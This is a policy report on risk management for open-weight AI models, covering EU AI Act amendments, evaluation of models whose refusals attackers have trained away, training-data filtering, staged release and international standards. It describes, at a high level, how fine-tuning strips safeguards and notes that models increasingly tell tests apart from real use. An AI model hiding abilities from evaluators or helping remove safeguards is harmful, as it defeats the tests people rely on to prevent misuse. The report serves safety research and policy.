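The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that it did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The 30B model's position is therefore unchanged.

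The changes most relevant to misuse are two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent and the other on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

This part of the Act bears most directly on the undressing tools that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face. Such a tool is clearly a system, with an operator who can switch it off. It is less clear whether an adapter that lets an image model reproduce one actress's face is a system, because it does nothing until someone combines it with the model and runs both. Regulators will probably have to decide whether this part of the Act covers publishing the adapter alone.

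The Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of certain systems built on general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports. That may make decisions about a company's chatbot more consistent, but it adds little for a model with no company behind it.

### A lighter role for projects without a company

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, defines the role of "open-source software steward", which might suit distributed projects better than "provider". The Act sets security rules for digital products and places most duties on manufacturers. But much commercial software relies on free components that non-profit foundations maintain and do not sell, and the Act gives these foundations the role of steward.

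A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. It must cooperate with the authorities and write a security policy that covers how developers handle flaws. It must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

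The AI Act has no equivalent role, and the Omnibus did not add one. The existing role would not be enough, because it concerns cybersecurity and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software. A similar role for AI would solve some practical problems. A foundation acting as steward of the 30B model could staff the mailbox for reports, sign the release, keep the data records and answer the AI Office's letters. Maintainers would also no longer be unsure whether they were personally the provider.

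The project would have to give up some informality, because a steward needs legal status. An existing foundation could take on several projects at once, much as software foundations do, so that each project wouldn't have to create its own legal entity.

A bigger difficulty is that the steward's duties assume developers can repair flaws after release. A steward for AI models would have to do its most important work before the upload, by making sure somebody had assessed the misuse risk and delaying release if the result was bad. Contributors might resist giving an outside body that power, and in a DiLoCo run any site could publish its own copy anyway.

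Lawmakers would also have to stop companies from using a friendly foundation to avoid their duties. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by excluding manufacturers from the role of steward. An AI version would need a similar rule for a company that pays for most of the training, chooses the data and then leaves a foundation to answer for the model.

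## Testing open models as an attacker could change them, 2025 to 2026

People who want to misuse a model can retrain it first. Anyone who checks the 30B model before its upload therefore has to choose between testing the finished file, with its trained refusals in place, and testing a retrained version. The safety institutes tested models with their refusals in place in their joint exercises.

### What a test of the released model misses

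A model can do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. Roughly,

score = share of questions the model answers × share of those answers that are right.

Suppose the 30B model answers only 2% of a set of dangerous questions and gets 60% of those right. Its score is 1.2%, which looks safe. If someone trains away the refusals, the model answers every question and could score about 60% without learning anything new.

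*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before and after retraining. On long written questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it always refused. A retrained version scored above 20%, the company's approximate baseline for human experts.

Attackers can also teach a model new skills, connect it to tools or let it attempt a task repeatedly. Wei argues in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that a model has no fixed level of safety, because the risk grows with an attacker's freedom to improve it. Many misusers would not have to retrain a model themselves. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the number of open models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

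*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers free software for measuring how a model differs with and without its safeguards. The difference tends to grow with model size, because a larger model can do more once its refusals are removed. The toolkit's makers found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models were testing safety rigorously.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the model it could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not create such a model from scratch.

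Researchers trained an open model to stop refusing requests, and its refusal rate on unsafe ones fell to nearly 0% without much loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be good at hacking, using 264 practice challenges from competitions.

The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

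On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by very little. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. In further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

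Training for hacking barely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints no model completed a simulated attack on a network. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

An attacker could make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably attract attention.

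### From the results to the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached that level even with OpenAI's own training methods. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI then published the weights.

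The second answer is a marginal-risk argument, but OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss and not the rival models it was compared with, so the rivals' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The added risk from gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the results suggest, but the models already released may have been more dangerous than anyone had measured. Because the baseline rises with each release, Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute risk.

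The first answer is less certain than it sounds, because OpenAI's training data for the attack was fairly small and its tools were simple. A better-prepared attacker might have got further. Most of the biology tests were also harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Still, testing a modified model was a much better basis for a decision than counting how often the released model refused.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR (2025) counted eight. In one useful change, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overstated the models' performance and ran all the models again.

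METR could not find out exactly where OpenAI set the threshold for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders could examine how OpenAI measured the model, but not how close the result came to stopping the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release, which would make it harder for a company to keep its thresholds private.

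OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers, or well-meaning modifiers, with more resources than the study assumed. That second group matters a great deal for open models, because if a biology start-up spent heavily on retraining gpt-oss for honest research and published the result, a would-be weapon-maker could download a more capable model without the start-up's money or expertise.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

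Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge underneath them is still there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning the knowledge in the first place. The work brought together the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers. Their full filter works in two stages:

1. Software searches every training document for a list of biological terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of them to need any further check.
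2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain dangerous material. The software removes those that score above a set limit.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, each on a total of 550 billion tokens. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage of filtering and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

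The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

The filtered models also withstood harmless retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of the best safeguards of the older kind. So if the 30B model never learned the dangerous knowledge, the clinic that fine-tunes it on medical letters is unlikely to introduce that knowledge by accident.

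O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on standard tests of subjects other than biology, but removing so many documents could still have effects that those tests miss.

The results are harder to interpret in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material is the bigger obstacle. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless substitute used in the study and its tests, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise. The expense and expertise required might stop a lone novice but are unlikely to stop a government.

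### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. An attacker could supply such passages using a search engine or a folder of scientific papers.

They reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may find a paper but not understand it, and a model could explain it. Another technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material and helped when the user supplied the text. None of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

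Filtering is also much better suited to preventing misuse that depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents. A persuasive message to a bank's customers needs no rare facts, so a filter would have to remove much of ordinary language to stop a model from writing one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering will not reliably prevent toxic language or a general willingness to obey harmful requests.

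OpenAI had less encouraging results. It cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The two findings are compatible, because a model may still learn most of what is in a large collection from half of it, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything relevant. But their models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and larger models might work out some of the missing facts.

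Biological models raise this problem too. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built tests for biological models, including tests of how well they predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses. The tests check whether attempts to limit such models hold up. A filter that looks for suspicious words would not transfer directly to a model that learns from genetic sequences.

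*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), whose authors include Bengio and Hadfield-Menell, sets out 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation and other areas. The paper describes research on safety tools specific to open weights as still limited.

### Filtering in a distributed project

Filtering has the advantage of happening before anyone can download the 30B model. It also requires no legal entity or control over users.

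The cost is small. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the second stage used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Training took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations,

so the filter took about 1.9 × 10²⁰. Its work depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model. The 30B model learns from 2 trillion tokens, about 3.6 times as much text, so filtering would take roughly 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.2% of the 3.6 × 10²³ needed for training. This assumes that the same share of documents needs the second check.

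Coordinating the work would be harder. A filter has to recognise dangerous material in every language of the training text, and contributors in 25 countries would be well placed to help with that. In a DiLoCo run, every site would have to apply the same filter to its share of the text, and the other sites might not notice if one didn't.

The project would also have to be slightly less open, because an attacker could use a complete list of the removed documents to find what to read. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the removed text, which seems a sensible compromise.

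### One family of models in 37

Few developers test open models in proportion to these risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, argues that most existing evaluation methods suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. The paper proposes four practices for proportional evaluation and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

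Some developers may have done more testing than they published, but outsiders can seldom give credit for unpublished tests. A hospital or hosting platform choosing among these models would usually have had little evidence about what happens when someone modifies them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

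The shortage of tests matters more as open models improve. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable on hacking tests to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found gaps of 6 to 10 months.

OpenAI's 2025 finding that gpt-oss was poor at hacking applies only to that model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that, in a test, GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

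### Outsiders testing a published model

Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can do the testing the developer left out. Some of this work is quite cheap. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, paid for its own first trial of a benchmark on terrorist misuse. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, it describes grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 leading models. It found that modified versions of open models had almost no guardrails left.

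The questions came from a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. The trial collected an average of about 92 answers per model, so it could not have tested every model on every kind of misuse. It is better evidence of a large difference between original and modified models than of small differences between different companies' models.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind them on safety. Government tests may leave out misuse. NIST's published results for Kimi K2 Thinking include its scores in mathematics and its agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, neither of which is good evidence of how it could help a criminal.

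Outside tests can be hard to interpret when several things change at once. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the version on the developer's own service, which had a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, with the official weights running elsewhere, which had neither. If the second version gives more harmful answers, either the missing filter or the missing reasoning could be responsible. Testing all four combinations of the two settings would help separate their effects.

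If a test gives a bad result after release, it is too late to withhold the weights, but the next project can use that result as a better baseline for judging marginal risk.

### What volunteers could afford

The 30B project could test a retrained copy of its model, though on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's study, which it could not repeat in full. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. The 30B model is about 4.3 times as large as the model they attacked, so the same amount of retraining would take around 148 processor-hours. That would cost about $600, assuming each processor rents for $4 an hour.

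| Measure | Likely cost | Could the 30B project do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with one that others have studied | Low, using public tests | Yes |
| Filter the training text | About 0.2% of training compute, plus people's time | Yes, but only before training |
| Retrain a copy on harmless substitute material and test it | About $600 per attempt | Yes, with some expert help |
| Simulate an attacker with OpenAI's assumed budget | At least $1 million | No |

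The $600 estimate excludes the labor of designing the attack and interpreting the results. A single failed attempt also proves little, because someone else may find a better method. NIST's draft guidelines had already advised developers to fine-tune a model if necessary to measure what it can do, and the estimate suggests that a small project can follow some of that advice.

The volunteers would have to be careful with the retrained copy, because if it proved dangerous, they would have made the kind of model they wanted to keep from attackers. OpenAI did not release its retrained versions. A project that shares everything among 200 people should instead leave this testing to two or three people, on a machine the others cannot reach, and agree in advance when to delete the copy.

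The project could also match its testing to the model's ability. If the 30B model is clearly weaker than open models that others have already retrained and tested, a comparison may be enough. If it is about as good, the volunteers should retrain a copy themselves. If it beats every open model at biology or hacking, they should find outside experts before publishing it. This approach depends on someone having tested the older models properly, and RAND's review suggests that suitable comparisons are scarce.

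### Sharing the work with safety institutes

A government institute could run the expensive tests once for a model that thousands of people will modify. It could retrain the popular open models in each family, publish the results in general terms and keep the dangerous copies secure. Volunteers could then compare their own models with a reliable reference instead of repeating the work.

*Deep Ignorance* is a good precedent. The British institute contributed researchers experienced in attacking models, EleutherAI led the training, and the company CoreWeave donated processors for developing the filters. A project with members in 25 countries could approach any institute willing to help, without first getting ten governments to agree.

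American help with testing may be harder to get. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. The US centre tests some of them by other routes, but a volunteer project cannot count on being chosen. Testing is also becoming less reliable for everyone. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

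### Publishing in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model further only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. For example, a developer might first offer a model through its own service, then give the weights to selected testers, and publish them only if the results are acceptable.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That eleven-day gap is long enough for many automated tests but not for much retraining. OpenAI had already developed its method when it asked METR for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, which is nearly three weeks.

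Outsiders can use a hosted service to find jailbreaks and common forms of misuse, but they can't find out what a retrained model could do unless they can also fine-tune it. Testers usually need the weights to do that, and each additional person who has the weights could leak them. The 30B project would have to rely on a few trusted testers or on an institute with secure computers.

The volunteers would struggle to pay for the hosted service, but they could delay the release instead. They might wait six weeks between the end of training and the upload, and decide before training which test results would lengthen the delay or cancel the release. In a DiLoCo run, every site operator would have to agree to wait.

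## Comparing and aligning risk-management standards, 2023 to 2026

Suppose the 30B model's volunteers retrain a copy, test it and write up the results before they release the model. A hosting platform in one country, a hospital in another and a regulator in a third may each want those results in a different form. With a shared standard, the volunteers could write one report for all three. No such standard seems to exist yet for assessing misuse before releasing weights. The bodies most likely to write it work through national delegations, which suits governments and companies better than scattered volunteers.

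### How a standard gets written

Worldwide AI standards come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. As Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, explains, one body represents each country, and all countries have an equal vote. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers. A standard normally goes through five steps:

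1. A member proposes a topic, and the others vote on whether to start work.
2. Experts nominated by the national bodies write a draft.
3. Members comment, and the experts revise the draft until they have settled most objections.
4. National bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. The experts deal with the remaining comments, and members vote again if the text has changed technically. ISO and IEC then publish it.

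Abstentions don't count. If all 39 participating members vote and nobody else does, ten votes against are enough to block a draft.

The whole process usually takes about three years, and ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years. Fort thinks this is too slow for AI. The committee also has to wait for its members to propose topics. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so volunteers may have to pay for a document before knowing whether it is useful.

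In Europe, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its standards go through similar stages, but larger countries' votes count for more. The important difference is that the European Commission can request a standard, known as a harmonised standard, to support a particular law. If the Commission approves the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials observe JTC 21's work but do not write the standards.

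The European AI standards are late. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft that passes the public enquiry could skip the final formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

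The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, 38 months after the request, which is faster than usual for a European standard. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average at six years, which the Commission hopes to cut to four.

### How volunteers could take part

The 30B project has no vote at ISO or CEN. Its contributors could ask to join the committees of their national standards bodies, and with members in 25 countries they could in principle reach more delegations than most companies. The rules differ between national bodies, though, and some charge for membership.

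Commenting on a finished draft is easier. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone from a CEN-CENELEC country can comment during a public enquiry without belonging to the national body. On a mailing list about open-source compliance, however, a contributor who signed as Lars urged others to find out early how commenting worked in their country, because they might have to register first.

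Regular participation takes much more time and effort. In *OSI welcomes the European Union's "Tech Sovereignty" package*, the Open Source Initiative complains of day-long meetings and decisions that people can make only by attending. Its European team spent almost all its working time getting open-source views heard, an effort it says "simply isn't repeatable for every new law". BigScience, whose members were spread across distant time zones, would have found these meetings very difficult.

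Confidentiality is another obstacle. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, participants should not share working documents outside the bodies involved. A volunteer could help write a clause on open models but could not post the draft in the project's chat for the other 199 contributors to comment on.

The EU pays some groups to take part. It gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million. It also funds two other organisations to represent small businesses and the environment. Open-source developers have no equivalent, but they gained some recognition under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the Open Source Initiative's *CRA standards request draft published*, the Act's draft standards request was the first in Europe to require attention to their needs. StandICT.eu (2026) points out that a duty to include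 open-source developers also requires them to organise, although they are neither an industry nor an interest group.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal might help, but Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. Adach (2026), writing for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects it to benefit open-source communities significantly. For now, the 30B volunteers would probably do best to send a few precise comments through an established open-source organisation and spend their own time testing the model.

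### Certifying an organisation that barely exists

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Senior managers must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation must assess and treat risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself, review the results and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it applies and why it omits any.

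An outside auditor can certify all this. The auditor first checks the documents, then whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year.

The 30B project would have trouble at almost every step. It has no senior managers and no legal entity to sign a contract with the auditor. Its contributors may leave before the first annual check. A foundation acting as steward could solve some of these problems, but an auditor would still have to decide whether the certificate covered only the foundation's staff or also a donor in another country training a complete copy of the model.

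The certificate would also cover the organisation, not the model. An auditor might correctly find that the project follows its own release policy, and a hospital might still download a version that a stranger had fine-tuned to ignore safety instructions. Someone who buys from a certified company can ask what the company did with its product, but with an open-weight model, people outside the audit may have made the relevant changes.

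Certification could still be useful for a hosting platform, or for a company such as Prime Intellect that coordinates a distributed run. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is a better fit for the volunteers. It adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI, and nobody needs a certificate to use it. An organisation defines what it is assessing and how it will judge risks. It then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks, decides what to do about them, and keeps the results under review. Volunteers could follow these steps in a shared document.

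Under the European Commission's checklist, reviewers prefer requirements on a product's design and properties to requirements on its maker's competence or resources. This principle would suit distributed projects. A standard for open weights could specify tests and records for the released files, whoever produced them.

EN 18286 supports a part of the AI Act that explicitly requires a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems, particularly high-risk ones.

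### How to read a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. NIST published one in January 2023 between its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, and the near-final text of ISO/IEC 23894. It later worked with Singapore on a crosswalk to the testing framework AI Verify, and with Japan on one to that country's AI guidelines for business. The work with Japan compared terms first, then the guidance itself.

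For example, under the NIST framework, organisations determine and document how much risk they will tolerate. The closest match in ISO/IEC 23894 is defining risk criteria. A project that has documented its limit for one can reuse that document for the other. If the crosswalk shows no match for a requirement, the project has more work to do to meet it.

Requirements matched in a crosswalk table cover similar topics, but meeting one does not necessarily satisfy the other, and a regulator need not accept the table. Crosswalks also go out of date. In March, NIST (2026) listed a revised Risk Management Framework among its coming work, so someone will have to check the existing tables against the new text.

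Comparing every pair of frameworks directly takes one table per pair, so *n* frameworks need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables. Four frameworks need 6 and ten need 45. With ten frameworks, matching the other nine to one central framework takes only nine tables, but users then have to go through two tables to compare most pairs, and small mismatches can add up.

### One requirement in four documents

A small crosswalk for one requirement, assessing misuse before releasing weights, shows that documents that appear to match can still differ considerably. It compares NIST's draft misuse guidelines (AI 800-1), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, ISO/IEC 23894 and China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A Chinese standards committee published the framework in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework is advisory, though China also has binding rules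 for AI services open to the public.

| | NIST AI 800-1 | EU Code of Practice | ISO/IEC 23894 | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the misuse risk that remains after safeguards | Assess systemic risks, including weapons and cyberattack, against limits chosen in advance | Identify, analyse and evaluate risks to the organisation's objectives | Test for safety risks, including misuse, and grade how serious they are |
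| Actor | The initial developer | A signatory whose model has systemic risk | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | Developers, service providers and users, with different advice for each |
| Trigger | Each planned deployment | Placing the model on the EU market, with updates later | The organisation's own plan | Development, then regular testing |
| Evidence | The level of access, the estimated risk and the reasons for accepting it | A detailed report to the AI Office | Records in a form the organisation chooses | Test reports and plans for improvement |

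All four documents cover risk assessment, but the duties differ a great deal. Only the Code is tied to a regulator that can demand more, and it does not apply to the 30B model unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. ISO/IEC 23894 has no rule specific to open weights. The Chinese framework addresses open models, warning that flaws in a base model can spread to models derived from it and that criminals can adapt the base model. It also recommends keeping sensitive weapons knowledge out of training data, but it has no specific test that a model must pass before its weights are published online.

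NIST and ISO define "risk" differently. NIST defines it by the probability and size of a harm, and its misuse guidelines count only the risk a model adds. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Suppose the volunteers worry that fraudsters will use their model and that a delayed release will drive away donors. Both are risks under the ISO definition, and the organisation largely decides how much each matters. NIST's misuse guidelines would count only the fraud. Under ISO/IEC 23894, however, organisations should consider effects on individuals and society, so a careful project could still give fraud proper weight.

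The European Commission examined whether companies could use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement. It ruled the standard unsuitable, concluding that the two had different ideas of risk and different overall objectives. European experts wrote EN 18286 to meet the requirement, a large effort to address differences that a quick crosswalk might have missed.

The event that triggers a risk assessment is just as important for open weights. Suppose the volunteers send the 30B model to ten outside testers a month before the upload. If one tester leaks the file, the effect is the same as publication. NIST's guidelines treat a change in who has access, and how much, as part of the deployment decision, so the project should assess this early access separately. Under the Code, sharing the model privately with ten testers would arguably not place it on the market. ISO/IEC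 23894 leaves the timing of the assessment to the project.

The documents also disagree on who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under NIST's draft and ISO/IEC 23894, the organisation decides for itself. A signatory of the Code also sets its own limits, but has to justify them to the AI Office. China's framework suggests grading a system by what it is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. That method suits a service with a known purpose better than an open model that one person may use for medical letters and another for fraud.

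The volunteers could prepare one file that would be useful under all four. It should contain:

- hashes of the model files they tested
- the attackers and harms they considered, and the existing tools they used as a baseline
- results with and without refusals, and how much effort went into removing them
- the limit on risk they agreed before training
- who decided to release the model, to whom, when and why

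This would cover most of the evidence in NIST's draft. A signatory's report under the Code would need considerably more, including information on outside evaluations and security. But adding to a good record is easier than reconstructing one for each country.

### From an institute's method to a standard

NIST AI 800-2, the US centre's draft on automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), shows how a safety institute's testing experience can start to become a standard. The centre released the draft on 30 January 2026, and NIST says it reflects the centre's experience of testing models with American AI organisations. The draft divides benchmark testing into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results.

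Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should document whether a benchmark measures what they care about directly or is only a proxy for it. They should consider carefully before giving a model internet access, since it may look up the answers. They should report uncertainty and avoid claiming more than the test supports. If a retrained copy of the 30B model gets 60% of 400 laboratory questions right, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. The volunteers could report the score and its margin of error, but they could not conclude from that alone that the model was safe, because written questions are only a proxy for laboratory work.

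Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered research findings on how reliably AI agents perform. The centre did not plan to publish the comments it received, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whose advice it took. Other institutes cited the draft before it was final. NAAIMES (2026), the Network's new abbreviation, refers evaluators to it for help with testing agents.

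To become an international standard, the method would have to enter the ISO process. A NIST pilot project could provide a route. In the pilot, NIST writes "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments and plans to submit to standards bodies. One of the first two covers AI testing, and the other covers documentation of models and datasets. In its *Outline* for the testing standard, NIST asks reviewers how the standard would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance. NIST lists the pilot separately from AI 800-2, so the centre's method might reach ISO only in part.

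If NIST submitted a text in early 2027 and SC 42 took three years, the standard would appear in 2030. Europe could then adopt it, but given the decision on ISO/IEC 42001, it might not count under the AI Act.

European standards are further along, though on a different subject. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says EN 18286 enters into force on 14 October 2026. Even after publication, the standard won't have the legal effect that companies want until the European Commission approves it. A draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

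The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. These standards may therefore help a company that builds a recruitment tool on the 30B model, but they will not help the volunteers decide whether to publish the model itself.

### Options for bringing the rules together

Fort proposes that safety institutes take part in standards work through three different groups of countries, and judges what each could do best.

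| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The full ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

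Fort, writing in 2024 before the US centre changed its mandate, was too hopeful about the smallest group. The Network has most of the members Fort had in mind but has published no threshold. Cooperation between the United States and China also looks harder now that one of the stated aims of NIST's computing laboratory is to "dominate in the AI technical standards arena". Fort's more modest suggestion, that institutes advise their countries' ISO delegations, still seems practical, because those delegations often lack deep knowledge of AI.

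**One common standard** would save the most work. The 30B project could follow a single text, and a hospital anywhere could require it in a contract. Countries without an institute would get a usable method without developing their own. But a standard written too early can entrench bad science. A standard based on *Deep Ignorance*, for example, might require every model to withstand 10,000 steps of retraining, though an attacker could probably run more. Developers would then aim for that number, which attackers would ignore. It would be safer to require a description of the attack and its cost, without setting a number of steps.

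Early standards may also favour large firms, which can send staff to every meeting. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The Commission cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that companies need to be involved because they have the expertise and will use the standards. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot easily check who is right. A headcount is also weak evidence of who writes the text. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 27 November 2026).

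**Mutual recognition of tests** means that one country accepts another's results without repeating the work. If five countries each wanted three retraining attempts on the 30B model, at the earlier estimate of $600 per attempt, the computing would cost $9,000. Sharing one set of results would cut that to $1,800 and save even more of the experts' time. Countries could accept the same measurements and still set different limits on risk. But they would first have to trust each other's laboratories, and in the Network's pilot even the same model and test produced different scores. Recognition could start with simple tests for which institutes have already agreed on the prompts and software.

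**A shared vocabulary and reporting form** would require less of governments. Each could keep its own laws while using the same definitions of "release", "retrained copy" and "baseline", and the same fields for results. Volunteers could complete the form without a lawyer, and institutes could compare projects that had never dealt with each other. A project could still fill in every field and publish a dangerous model, but an institute could at least see what the project knew when it decided to publish.

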